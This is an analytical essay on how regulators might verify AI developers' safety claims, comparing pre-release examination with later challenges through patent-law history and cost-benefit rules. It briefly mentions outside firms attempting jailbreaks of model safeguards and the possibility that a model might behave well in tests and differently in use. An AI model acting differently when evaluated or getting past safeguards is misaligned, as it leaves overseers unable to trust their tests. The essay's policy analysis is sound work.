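# Verifying AI developers' safety claims: examination before acceptance or challenge afterwards

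## What a safety claim is and the two ways to check it

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish documents about their dangers. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, release a "system card" with each major model, in which they report tests for dangerous abilities, describe the model's safeguards and explain why they consider it safe enough to release. Both companies have also published a safety framework, a set of rules a developer writes for itself on how it will assess and limit severe risks. A safety claim is any statement by a developer about a model's dangers, its safeguards, or the developer's compliance with its own framework.

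Governments and customers have to decide how far to rely on AI developers' safety claims. A regulator could employ experts to study each claim before accepting it. Or it could confirm only that the developer has filed the required documents, publish them, and leave outsiders to challenge any claims they believe are false. Whether this second approach can verify safety claims depends partly on the type of claim, because some are much easier to disprove than others.

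### Four kinds of safety claim

One kind of safety claim is that a model lacks a dangerous ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model does not reach the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, which concerns the ability to do AI research. Part of the evidence is a test using 41 real bugs from OpenAI's experiments, which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, below the level that OpenAI takes as a sign of High ability.

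A single convincing demonstration of the ability would show such a claim to be false. Failing to find the ability proves much less. OpenAI describes its own test results as "a lower bound on potential capabilities", since better prompting, further training or a longer run might bring out more. In cybersecurity tests on the same model, Irregular, an outside security laboratory, saw Astra solve 86 of 226 challenges in one suite but recorded no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's own staff let the model work on a widely used browser with up to 64 subagents (copies that share the task). After 29 hours it had a working attack on a build that lacked some protections, and after 12 more it had adapted the attack to the official release. The two results do not contradict each other, because the targets differed as well as the effort. But a developer with only Irregular's result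 could have claimed in good faith that the model could not break hardened software.

A developer can also decline to make this kind of claim. For an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had no definitive evidence of High cybersecurity ability, but applied the matching safeguards because it "cannot rule out" that level. Since OpenAI made no claim about the model's ability, a challenger can only dispute whether the safeguards are adequate.

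Claims that a safeguard works are less precise than they look. Anthropic concluded that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards on its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". A single jailbreak, a technique for getting a model to give help that its developer has trained it to refuse, would not disprove that claim. A challenger would have to show that finding the jailbreak took little time or skill. OpenAI gives more detail about Astra, reporting that four private firms attacked its safeguards, with feedback on which layer had blocked them, and that none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks, which it then acted to block.

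A safeguard can also fail without an attack if nobody has switched it on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were off for eleven months on contractor traffic. An outsider testing the public product could not have noticed. Outsiders learned of the lapse because Anthropic disclosed it in an August 2026 risk report.

Developers also claim to have followed their own frameworks. In February 2026 OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws" (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project, a watchdog group, had alleged that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself that OpenAI's framework required at High cybersecurity risk. To disprove a compliance claim, a challenger needs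 the text of the rule, which is public, and a record of what the developer did, which mostly is not. The parties also disagreed about what the rule meant. OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and argued that the safeguards apply only when a model also has long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It then relied on proxy tests to show that the model had no such autonomy. Its compliance claim therefore depended on a claim that the model lacked an ability, which is difficult to check.

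Finally, developers claim that the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's leadership determined that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for a public launch, drawing on an internal report the company has published only in summary. In its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) as "low rather than very low".

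It is hard to name an event that would show a rating like that to be false, since a catastrophe can occur even if the prior risk was low, and a year can pass without one even if the risk was high. The difficulty remains when the risk is given as a number. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches a standard under which risk becomes unacceptable when the yearly probability of an event that kills at least 1,000 people reaches 10⁻⁷. At that rate, such an event would happen on average once every ten million years, so nobody can check the claim by counting events.

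A challenger can attack the argument for a safety claim. The independent evaluator METR (2026) challenged a report in which Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from models automating research and development as very low. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support that rating, and named analytical rigour among its main concerns. Such a finding does not establish whether the risk is in fact low.

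Acceptable risk is also separate from compliance. Buhl and colleagues point out that a developer who shows it kept to its framework must still show that doing so avoids unacceptable risk. The framework's thresholds may be set too high or too low. An outsider who disputes a developer's compliance could therefore lose even though the model is dangerous, or win even though it is harmless.

### Examination, challenge and the formal check

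Ex ante examination is review of the substance of a claim before anyone accepts or relies on it. The examiner can be a government official or a private party. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that private auditors with deep access to non-public information verify developers' safety claims. Such an audit is an ex ante examination if it comes before release, and so is outside review of a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use).

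In an ex post challenge, an outside party disputes a claim after the developer has filed it or the regulator has accepted it. The challenger picks the claim, gathers the evidence and puts both before someone with the power to decide. Public criticism doesn't qualify, because nobody has to rule on it. After the Midas Project made its allegation, the California Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

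A formal check tests whether a filing is complete and in the required form, but not whether it is true. An official can do it with a checklist, confirming for example that the developer has published a framework, and that its report summarises the risk assessments and gives a reason for each redaction. An entirely false filing can pass, so a regulator who stops at the formal check depends on challengers to test whether the filing is true.

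The work of examination grows with the number of filings, while the work of challenge grows with the number of disputes. An examiner looks at every filing, but has limited time and uses only what the applicant supplies or a search finds. Challengers may know far more about a particular claim and have a strong motive to defeat it, but they check only the claims they have some reason to check. Until a challenger succeeds, other people rely on a claim that nobody has tested.

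The findings of an examination can also go out of date, because developers keep adjusting their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks. A regulator who examined every claim thoroughly before release would therefore still have some use for challenges afterwards.

### The life of a patent

Patent offices have used both methods for decades. A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, generally for up to twenty years from the date of filing. The applicant files a description that would let a skilled reader reproduce the invention, and numbered "claims" that define what the patent would cover. A safety claim corresponds to the applicant's assertion that the invention is new, not obvious and properly described, rather than to these numbered claims.

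The patent office first checks that the papers and fees are in order. An examiner, usually trained in science or engineering, then searches earlier patents and publications, which patent lawyers call prior art. The examiner objects to any claim that covers what was already known or obvious. The applicant argues back or narrows the claim, often over several rounds. If the examiner is satisfied, the office grants the patent.

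Some rights do not require this examination. The German patent office registers utility models, which are similar to patents but last for less time, without examining whether they are new. It leaves that question to anyone who later applies to cancel the registration. This is close to the arrangement under consideration for AI.

Outsiders can contest a patent after it is granted, though the procedures differ between Europe and the United States. At the European Patent Office, anyone may file an opposition within nine months of grant, without showing a personal stake. The opponent may argue, among other grounds, that the invention was not new, that it was obvious, or that the description does not let a skilled reader carry it out. A panel of the office then upholds, narrows or revokes the patent.

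The main American procedure is inter partes review ("between the parties"), available since 2012. Anyone except the owner may petition the US Patent Office, though a company that the owner has sued for infringement must do so within a year of the suit. The petitioner may argue only that the invention was not new or was obvious, and may rely only on earlier patents and printed publications. The office may take up a petition only if it finds the petitioner reasonably likely to defeat at least one of the patent's claims, and it can turn down petitions that meet this test. If it goes ahead, a panel of administrative judges normally decides within a year.

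The oldest way to challenge a patent is in court. A company sued for infringement can argue that the patent is invalid and that the office should never have granted it. American courts presume that a granted patent is valid and require clear and convincing evidence that it isn't, a higher standard of proof than in inter partes review. The office's decision to accept a claim therefore makes the claim harder to defeat in court.

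These contests review the examiner's work, but they also sometimes decide questions the examiner never considered. For example, an inventor can lose the right to a patent by selling the invention too long before filing, but an examiner who searches documents will rarely learn of a private sale. That evidence comes out in litigation, when the parties can demand records and question witnesses, so the court is the first body to examine it. Some safety claims are similar. Internal logs and witnesses can show whether a filter was running on a particular stream of traffic, but an examiner could not find this out by reading a system card, however carefully.

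### Why patents are a useful comparison, and where it may fail

Like AI developers, patent applicants make specialised technical claims that few outsiders can assess, and they profit if the patent office believes them. Patent offices have too few examiners for the number of applications, and each examiner has only hours for a case. The patent system also has a long record of results. European oppositions go back to around 1980 and US inter partes reviews to 2012. Because inventors often seek patents in both Europe and the United States, researchers can compare how different offices treated the same invention. AI safety claims have no comparable record, and the oldest are only a few years old.

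The comparison with patents could mislead in three ways, each of which needs testing. First, a larger share of AI developers' filings may matter. The US patent office grants more than 300,000 patents a year, and most of them never affect anybody, which is the basis of the legal scholar Mark Lemley's argument for light examination. Only a handful of developers build the most capable AI models, and a false claim about any of these models could matter a great deal. Skipping the unimportant filings may therefore save little, and examining every filing may be affordable.

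Patents and safety claims also differ in who holds the evidence. To challenge a patent as old or obvious, a challenger needs the patent and the prior art, which are both normally public. With safety claims, the developer holds most of the evidence. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly accessible products, which rarely reveal the exact conditions of a test or whether the developer held back bad results. Nobody outside OpenAI can rerun a test built from 41 of its internal bugs. METR's review of Anthropic's report drew on non-public material that Anthropic had chosen to share. Outsiders have better access to the evidence for some claims than for others. Anyone with an account can try to jailbreak a released model, but a compliance claim may depend on records that only employees have seen.

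The last difference is whether harm can be undone. A wrongly granted patent costs competitors sales and customers money, but revoking it ends the monopoly, and compensation can repair most of the damage. Harm from AI varies more in how reversible it is. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw it or switch a filter back on within hours, but it cannot recall a model that the public has already downloaded. A later ruling also cannot reverse a catastrophe of the size that the new state laws address. In California, the threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

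No government yet runs the full arrangement for AI, in which developers file safety claims, an office checks the form of those claims, and outsiders can bring challenges that somebody must decide. American state disclosure laws come close. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large developers to publish their frameworks and forbids materially false statements about them, but only the Attorney General can sue for penalties. According to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), New York and Illinois add disclosures that resemble registration, and only Illinois also requires independent audits. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes California's approach as trusting developers to design their own risk management while government bodies verify what they assert.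 The report adds that the state still has to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and assessment.

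## Deciding whether scrutiny can wait

Examining every safety claim before release would take experts, money and time. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often examiners would catch a false claim and how much harm the claim would have done if accepted. Patent scholars have debated the same choice for twenty-five years, first with estimates and later with data.

### Lemley's case for light examination

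Lemley (2001), in *Rational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, argued that the US Patent Office was right not to examine applications too closely. Examiners spent an average of 18 hours on each application, spread over two or three years, and Lemley accepted that many bad patents got through. But of roughly two million patents in force, only about 2,000 a year were involved in lawsuits and 125 in trials. Lemley estimated that at most 2% of patents are ever litigated and fewer than 0.2% go to trial, and guessed that about 5% are either litigated or licensed for royalties. Nearly two-thirds lapse early because their owners stop paying the fees.

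Lemley then estimated the cost of doubling the examiner's time to 36 hours. Applicants were filing about 275,000 applications a year and spending $4.33 billion on them, much of it on lawyers. Lemley assumed they would pay $30,000 for a typical application instead of $20,000 because they would have more objections to answer. Applications and grants would each fall by a tenth. The yearly cost would rise by $1.52 billion.

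The savings would come from avoiding disputes. The median patent lawsuit cost each side $799,000 up to the end of discovery, when the parties exchange evidence, and $1.5 million if it went through trial and appeal. Lemley put the national bill at $2.1 billion a year, plus $524 million for negotiating licences out of court. If a tenth of patents disappeared, these costs would fall by a tenth, or $262 million, and society would spend nearly six dollars for each dollar saved.

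Because several of these inputs were guesses, Lemley tried others. Assuming that owners license 15% of patents, at a higher cost for each, raised the savings to $476 million. Assuming that the extra hours stopped every patent that a court would later hold invalid raised the savings to $1.21 billion, still less than the cost. The savings came close to the cost only if examination became so reliable that courts could stop hearing validity disputes. Lemley thought the money would be better spent on the few patents that matter, where it would buy more than a thousand extra hours of work on each litigated patent.

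Lemley did not recommend abolishing examination. Before supporting a pure registration system, he wanted better estimates of how many spurious patents people would register and enforce. He also thought it useful that examiners make applicants narrow their claims. An AI regulator that made only a formal check would therefore go further than Lemley was willing to go with patents.

### Frakes and Wasserman's reply

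Lemley had to assume what longer examination would achieve. Frakes and Wasserman (2019), in *Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office*, estimated it using the fact that examiners get less time for each application when they move up a pay grade. Each promotion cuts the time by 10 to 15 percent, according to the Illinois News Bureau. For applications on artificial intelligence, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours at the lowest grade studied to 23.4 at the highest. Because the office assigns applications to examiners largely at random within a technical unit, Frakes and Wasserman could compare the same examiner's decisions before and after a promotion. They did this across 3.9 million applications, allowing for experience.

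Examiners with less time granted more patents, and the extra grants look like mistakes. When inventors also applied abroad, the European and Japanese patent offices were seven percentage points less likely to allow inventions passed by top-grade American examiners, who get less time, than those passed by examiners at the lowest grade. Applications handled by top-grade examiners also led to lawsuits 78% more often.

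From these results Frakes and Wasserman simulated a doubling of examination time. Grants would fall by 27%, or roughly 80,000 patents a year by the count in Jotwell, an online journal in which law professors review new scholarship. The extra staff time would cost $660 million. The savings came under three heads:

- Lawsuits. The authors counted pairs of one patent and one lawsuit, and expected 2,436 fewer of them out of 5,561, a fall of 44%. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) gives the cost of a pair as $234,761, which makes $572 million a year. Since the lawsuits lie some years ahead, the authors discounted this to $491 million.
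- Reviews at the Patent Office. There would be 272 fewer, worth $112 million after discounting.
- Applicants' legal fees. Better first reviews would mean about half a round less argument for each application, saving $301 million.

The total is $904 million, well above the cost. Contrary to Lemley, Frakes and Wasserman concluded that society would do better to invest in the Patent Office than to rely on litigation to remove bad patents.

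The result depends heavily on the legal fees. Without them, the savings are $603 million, less than the $660 million staff cost, and in one comparison with Lemley the authors cautiously set the fee savings at zero. The litigation figure is also uncertain, ranging from $432 million to $2.3 billion depending on how much money is at stake in a typical case. The result is less sensitive to the staff cost. The *Online Appendix to Irrational Ignorance at the Patent Office* (2019) raises the allowance for overheads from 2.04 to 2.5 times salary, which would bring the cost to about $810 million, still below the $904 million in total savings. Jotwell's reviewer asks whether the office could find enough new examiners of the same quality, and whether an effect seen at promotions would hold for a general increase in hours. However, the $904 million leaves out all the harm bad patents do to people who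 never go to court, such as higher prices and abandoned research.

### Which inputs produce the disagreement

Lemley calculates that longer examination would produce a net loss of $1.26 billion a year, while Frakes and Wasserman calculate a net gain of $244 million. The gap is about $1.5 billion, leaving aside inflation and the growth in filings between the two papers. Lemley expected longer examination to cut litigation by 10%, and Frakes and Wasserman expected 44%, but this difference doesn't fully explain the gap. Using 44% in Lemley's calculation yields savings of only $1.15 billion, which still leaves a net loss.

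More than three-quarters of the gap comes from the cost of examination. Lemley assumed that a stricter examiner creates more work for the applicant's lawyers. Frakes and Wasserman found signs that a less hurried examiner creates less work for them, because the first rejection is more precise and the argument ends sooner. Unlike Lemley's, their estimate is based on data, so it deserves more weight, though it extrapolates a long way.

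Ghosh and Kesan (2004), in *What Do Patents Purchase?*, had already objected that Lemley's adding of examination costs to litigation and licensing costs hides the question of who ought to pay. Applicants pay most of the cost of examination, while litigation and licensing costs fall partly on competitors and the public. Ghosh and Kesan also thought that avoided legal bills understate what society gains from better examination. Both points apply to AI, where the developer could pay for an examination but strangers would suffer much of the harm from a false claim.

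### A break-even rule

A regulator can put the choice in a single inequality. Examine a filing before accepting it when

c < e × d × [q(K + hT) + (1 − q)H]

The left side, c, is the cost of examining one filing. On the right, e is the share of filings that contain a false claim and d is the share of those that examination catches, so e × d is the chance that examining a filing stops a false claim. The expression in square brackets is the average cost of a false claim that gets through. With probability q, somebody later challenges the claim and wins. The challenge costs K, and the claim does h of harm a month for the T months before the ruling. With probability 1 − q, nobody corrects the claim, and it does H of harm over its whole life.

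Examiners also reject some true claims. If they reject a share r of true claims, and each wrong rejection causes a loss of W, the left side becomes c + (1 − e) × r × W.

| | Patents, doubling examination time | AI safety claims, all assumed |
|---|---|---|
| c | $1,540 | $5 million |
| e × d | 18.6% | 10% × 50% = 5% |
| q | 3.4% | 50% |
| K | $223,000 | $2 million |
| T | 103 months | 12 months |
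| h | not known | $1 million a month |
| H | not known | $24 million |

The patent column comes from Frakes and Wasserman, except for T, which is Lemley's average time from grant to a final court ruling. Dividing $660 million by 430,056 applications gives c. Dividing the 80,000 prevented grants by the same number of applications gives e × d, assuming every one of those grants would have been a mistake. The 2,708 lawsuits and reviews avoided equal 3.4% of the 80,000 patents. Counting each as a successful challenge favors waiting, since patent owners win some of them.

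Multiplying e × d by q and K gives about $1,400 per application. The extra examination costs $1,540, so dispute costs alone do not quite justify it. The shortfall is a little over $700 per wrongly granted patent. If the average bad patent does more harm than that to competitors and customers, the extra examination is worth its cost, even with no savings on applicants' legal fees. For example, if one bad patent in a thousand did $1 million of damage, the average harm would be at least $1,000.

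The threshold is much higher on Lemley's figures. Spending $1.52 billion to stop 15,000 patents costs about $101,000 for each. Savings on litigation and licensing cover $17,500 of that, so the average bad patent would have to do about $84,000 of further harm to justify the spending. One such harm is the payments that owners of bad patents extract from firms unwilling to go to court, which Lemley estimated at no more than $443 million a year, or about $30,000 for each patent stopped.

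With either set of figures, the result depends almost entirely on H, because more than 96% of the bad patents are never contested. Lemley did not measure H, but he thought it was small because companies seldom search for other people's patents, and investors know that a patent may be invalid and discount it accordingly. Frakes and Wasserman did not measure H either, but their conclusion holds even if H is small.

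Wrong rejections could change the result. Lemley left them out of the main calculation, though he called that unrealistic. Jotwell reports that applicants rejected by hurried examiners are no more likely than others to appeal, which suggests that haste mostly produces wrong grants. Still, the net gain of $244 million is only $567 per application, so it would disappear if longer examination wrongly denied one applicant in a hundred a patent worth $57,000.

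The value of q also depends on examination. *The Patent Quality Control Process* (Chiou, 2009) models bargaining between a patent owner who knows how strong the patent is and a challenger who does not. In the model, owners of weak patents are more willing to settle, so the patents that reach court tend to be the strong ones. When weak patents are common, stricter examination can make challengers more likely to defeat the weak patents that remain. A regulator who cut examination because q was high might therefore lower q.

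### The same rule with AI figures

Lemley's argument depends on unimportant filings, most of which AI disclosure laws filter out. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) explain in *Catastrophic Liability* that the European Union presumes a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It presumes a large market impact once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to the model. A regulator under such a law would receive perhaps a few dozen filings a year, mostly about models in wide use.

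No one has measured the values in the table's AI column. We use them to see which ones matter. Suppose a thorough examination costs $5 million, one filing in ten contains a materially false claim, and examiners catch half of these claims. Suppose also that challengers defeat half of the remaining false claims, taking a year and spending $2 million on each, and that a model stays in use for two years.

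In the first case, a false claim causes only ordinary harm, such as fraud or leaked data, which costs $1 million a month. The total cost to society is $14 million if a challenge succeeds and $24 million if the claim goes uncorrected, an average of $19 million. Examination has a 5% chance of preventing that loss, which is worth $950,000. Because examination costs $5 million, the regulator should wait for challengers.

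If the public also runs an extra risk of one in a thousand each year of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion while the false claim stands, the expected harm rises by $1 billion a year. The average cost of a false claim that gets through is then about $1.5 billion, and examination is worth $76 million per filing, fifteen times its cost.

The answer therefore depends on a probability that nobody knows. With the other assumptions unchanged, examination breaks even when the extra yearly risk of a trillion-dollar catastrophe is about one in 18,500. For a $1 billion disaster, California's threshold, the extra risk would have to exceed 5% a year. Someone who accepts all the other numbers here but thinks trillion-dollar outcomes are far-fetched can still reasonably prefer to wait.

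Delay matters nearly as much. If examiners wrongly reject 5% of true claims and each mistake costs $200 million in lost use of the model, that adds an average of $9 million to the cost of each filing. If the model is worth $50 million a month to its users, a review that delays release by one month brings the total to $64 million, which is still below $76 million. A second month brings it to $114 million, making examination the more expensive option. Lemley noticed the same asymmetry in patents, where slower examination delays every applicant but a lawsuit delays only the parties to it.

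The value of d also differs greatly between kinds of claim. Examiners who can run their own tests may have a fair chance of finding a dangerous ability. For lapses that leave no trace in the filing, such as a filter left off, d may be close to zero. If d is 1%, examination is worth only $1.5 million per filing, even with the risk of catastrophe included.

### Harm that a ruling cannot undo

The term hT is correct only if harm stops when the challenger wins. If the public has already downloaded the model, the harm continues, and the average cost of a false claim is qK + H however quickly the ruling comes. With the AI figures above, this raises the value of examination from $76 million to $101 million, and the value rises further if copies stay in use for more than two years.

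Even for a model that stays on its developer's servers, faster or more reliable challenges reduce the risk less than one might expect, because a catastrophe is as likely in the first month as in the twelfth. If challengers defeated all false claims after a year, rather than half, examination would still be worth $51 million per filing. Before counting the costs of delay and wrong rejections, waiting is cheaper only if challengers defeat every false claim within about five weeks.

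Examination just before release may also come too late. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, compare AI models with medicines, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve. There is little danger that someone will seize a drug that fails its trials and put it to another use, and the FDA can reverse an approval by taking the drug off the market. A trained model, by contrast, is a file that a thief can copy before the developer releases it. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether a regulator should approve large training runs, or the data centres that store the resulting models, as well as releases.

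### Shavell's conditions

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) gives a more general economic account of when society can leave safety to later proceedings. It compares regulation with liability, under which whoever causes harm pays for it afterwards. Liability works well when private parties know more about the risks than the regulator does, could pay for the harm they might cause, and would probably be sued by their victims. Shavell also considered administrative cost, which the break-even rule already includes.

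One advantage of challenging a safety claim over relying on liability is that a challenge can succeed before anyone is hurt, whereas victims sue afterwards. But if the challenge fails or comes too late, only the prospect of paying damages is left to make the developer careful.

AI comes closest to meeting the condition about knowledge. Developers know more about their models than regulators do, which in Shavell's theory favours liability, because liability lets the better-informed party decide how much care to take. Developers' greater knowledge is a much weaker argument for a system of challenges, because outsiders have so little of the evidence. A government may also know things that a developer does not, such as which groups are trying to make biological weapons.

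An AI developer plainly could not pay for catastrophic harm. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) shows how this weakens precautions before any accident happens. A firm chooses its level of care by weighing the cost of precautions against what it expects to pay. A firm with $50 billion in assets that might cause $1 trillion of damage will take only the precautions that suit a $50 billion accident. If it also has an even chance of escaping a lawsuit, it will behave as though the accident would cost $25 billion. When assets or the chance of a suit are low enough, regulation does better than liability.

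Insurance would not close a gap of that size. Kierans and colleagues point to American nuclear power, where the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps liability for an accident at the most insurance the industry can buy. A reactor accident can do more damage than that, but the cap limits what victims can collect. Weil, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes for which nobody could pay compensation. Weil therefore proposes a form of punitive damages in smaller cases, where developers can still pay, to charge them for the risk of catastrophe.

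The chance of being sued is harder to judge. Shavell observes that victims often fail to sue when the harm is hard to trace to its source or spread thinly over many people. If a model helped a terrorist to make a pathogen, the victims would have to show that the help came from that model and that it made a difference. If a model were used for many small frauds, no single victim would lose enough to justify a lawsuit. Victims could sue much more easily over an accident at a known company that had records of what its model did.

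Two of the three conditions therefore count against relying on later proceedings for catastrophic harm, one of them decisively. For ordinary harm from a wealthy developer, the conditions mostly support doing so. Shavell found that societies tend to regulate activities with large hazards to health or the environment, and thought this sensible. Writing about AI in Lawfare, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung similarly give liability a subsidiary role, and would probably choose administrative regulation if forced to pick one. Weil disagrees, arguing that the basic problem is that developers impose risks on others without paying for them, and that liability addresses this directly. That is a good argument for making developers pay, but it works only with the punitive damages Weil proposes, because ordinary damages leave out the largest risks.

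### The case against approval regimes

A regulator persuaded by all this must still be able to examine developers' claims. Carpenter and Ezell find that AI lacks much of what the FDA relies on when it approves a drug. A drug's molecule stays the same after approval, but an AI model changes when somebody trains it further or connects it to new tools, and it is unclear when the result counts as a new product. The FDA can also see that a company is running a trial, whereas an AI developer can build and test a model without telling anyone. Very large training runs, however, are hard to hide from the firms that supply the computing power.

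The most serious difficulty is measuring the risk. Doctors have studied for decades how drugs damage the liver, and can put a probability on it. Carpenter and Ezell doubt that anyone can yet do the same for the AI harms that matter, or even list them all. Testers look for the failures they have thought of. Banks' stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Training might also teach an advanced model to behave well in tests and differently in use. In the break-even rule, d may therefore be low, and nobody would know how low. An approval could then do harm by persuading customers to drop precautions they would otherwise have taken.

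Examiners may also favour the applicant. Lemley notes that in the 1990s the Patent Office described its mission as "helping our customers get patents", and that examiners had to write out their reasons for a rejection but not for a grant. The office also had a financial incentive to grant patents. Wasserman told the Senate Judiciary Committee that application fees covered less than half the cost of examination, and that the office covered the rest with fees it collected only when it granted a patent. An examiner of AI developers that depended on fees from a handful of them would be at least as exposed to this incentive. Boyer and Porrini modelled a regulator that gives too much weight to the profits of the firms it oversees, and found that it can do better or worse than strict liability, depending on the costs involved.

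A regulator can also give too little attention to a product after approving it. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008 on condition that their makers do further research. Five years later, the companies had fulfilled 26 of 85 of these commitments. The FDA is an old and powerful agency, and an office for AI would start with fewer staff and less experience.

These objections weigh more heavily against a rule that an official must approve every model before release than against a review that informs the public but cannot stop a release. Such a review causes little delay, though it also prevents less. The difficulty of measuring risk does not favour later challenge either, because a tribunal would have to judge the same uncertain evidence as an examiner, and people would already be using the model.

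## Checking a filing for form

A regulator that decides not to examine safety claims before release still has to decide what to accept as a filing. A formal check is quick and cheap. It lets an official establish who is making a claim, about which model and on what date, and keep a copy that the developer cannot later alter. Anyone with a list of required documents can also spot what is missing. For example, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, mention that the developer xAI had committed to sharing its test results but released Grok 4 without a model card, a document much like a system card.

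Checking a filing for form does not show that anything in it is true. Several governments have granted patents after checking only the form of the application, and their experience suggests what can go wrong.

### The United States, 1793 to 1836

Under the first American patent law, passed in 1790, a board of three senior officials could refuse a patent if the invention was not new or important enough. Congress replaced that law in 1793. The State Department read the new law as giving the Secretary of State no power to refuse a patent for lack of novelty. Anyone who paid the fee and filed papers in the proper form received one.

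In April 1836 Senator Ruggles described the results in *Senate Report Accompanying Senate Bill No. 239*. The government had issued an average of 26 patents a year in the 1790s, and 776 in 1835. Many were void because they overlapped with other patents or covered machines long in common use. The Patent Office kept models of patented machines, and people would copy one, change a trivial detail and apply for their own patent in the next room. They then sold the rights, state by state or county by county, to buyers who could not tell that the patent was worthless. Ruggles reported an estimate that Americans paid several hundred thousand dollars a year for void patents.

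Other owners patented things already in public use and travelled the country threatening to sue the users. The patent carried the government's seal, and most people paid. Honest inventors lost too, because the public had come to distrust all patents.

Throughout the period, courts could declare these patents invalid, so the country had a system of later challenge. But many bad patents went unchallenged because a lawsuit cost more than the payment the owner demanded. Registration made this worse by giving worthless patents an official appearance.

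Ruggles was arguing for a bill to bring back examination, and he gave no count of the void patents. Some of the growth in lawsuits probably came from the rapid growth of manufacturing, which the same report describes with enthusiasm. But Congress was persuaded and passed the bill that July. By late 1837 the office had two examiners. One of them also edited the *Journal of the Franklin Institute*, and told its readers that the office would reject a large class of applications before the public saw them.

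### Australia and France

Australia tried to keep the speed of registration without giving unexamined patents legal force. In 2001 it introduced the "innovation patent", which had a term of eight years and required less inventiveness than a standard patent. The patent office, IP Australia, granted one automatically once the application passed a check of its form. The owner could not enforce it until an examiner had certified it.

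*The economic impact of innovation patents* (Johnson, Mitra-Kahn and colleagues, 2015) found that Australia's innovation patent system did little for most of the small firms and private inventors it was supposed to help. Of these applicants, 83% never obtained an enforceable right, and 74% filed once and never again. The system cost them more than A$10 million a year in fees and paperwork.

An owner could lack an enforceable right because an examiner had refused to certify the patent or because the owner had never asked for certification, so these figures do not show that 83% of the inventions were old or obvious. Courts tested about three innovation patents a year, or one for every 500 applications. Competitors therefore had to guess which ones would ever matter. Johnson and colleagues counted this uncertainty among the costs of the system but could not quantify it.

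ACIP's *Review of the Innovation Patent System*, by a government advisory council, at first found too little evidence to recommend either keeping or abolishing innovation patents. The council then supported abolition in 2015, and the Productivity Commission, another advisory body, did so in 2016, according to IP Australia's *Phasing out of the innovation patent system*. The Commission's main reasons, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Productivity Commission's first scalps*, were that the standard of inventiveness was too low and that the patents hindered small firms' innovation more than they helped it. Australia stopped taking new applications in August 2021. Its experience is only weak evidence against formal checks, because a low standard would have caused trouble even with full examination.

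King & Wood Mallesons' *Too early to pull the plug on innovation patents* describes a rejected reform the council had considered, which would have required applicants to request examination within three years and allowed them to use the word "patent" only after certification. An AI regulator could adopt both parts of the Australian approach by giving an unexamined filing no legal benefit, such as a defence in a lawsuit or an advantage in bidding for government contracts, and forbidding developers to describe the filing as an approval.

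France strengthened both examination and later challenge in 2020. Its patent office had previously searched the prior art and published the results, but could not refuse an application on the ground that the invention was obvious. A 2019 law gave it that power over applications filed from 22 May 2020. Opponents can now also contest a new French patent at the office within nine months of grant. France kept the utility certificate, a cheaper right granted without a search, and extended its term from six years to ten.

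There is little evidence on how many unexamined rights are bad. Johnson and colleagues counted 59 countries that offered a lesser kind of patent, some of them after examination, but found few empirical studies. Most evaluations had asked attorneys or patent owners whether they valued the system, and their answers are weak evidence of its effect on everyone else.

### What American examiners still leave to challengers

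American patents have never been fully examined, even since 1836. Examiners cannot find some of the relevant facts, such as the private sales mentioned earlier. Another inventor's earlier application may still be secret when the examiner searches. An examiner also cannot foresee every product the owner will later assert the patent against. A court may read the patent's wording broadly enough to cover a rival's new product, and it becomes clear only then that the same reading also covers something old. The wording of OpenAI's framework likewise came into dispute only after the Midas Project's complaint.

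The United States still has a registration system for points that patent examiners do not consider, and giving examiners more time would not change this. Yet courts presume that a patent is valid on these points too. An AI regulator could avoid this mistake by recording what it checked in each filing and giving its acceptance no weight on anything else.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

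California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires these companies to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including thresholds for dangerous abilities, safeguards, the use of outside testers, protection against theft of the model, and risks from the company's own use of it. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days.

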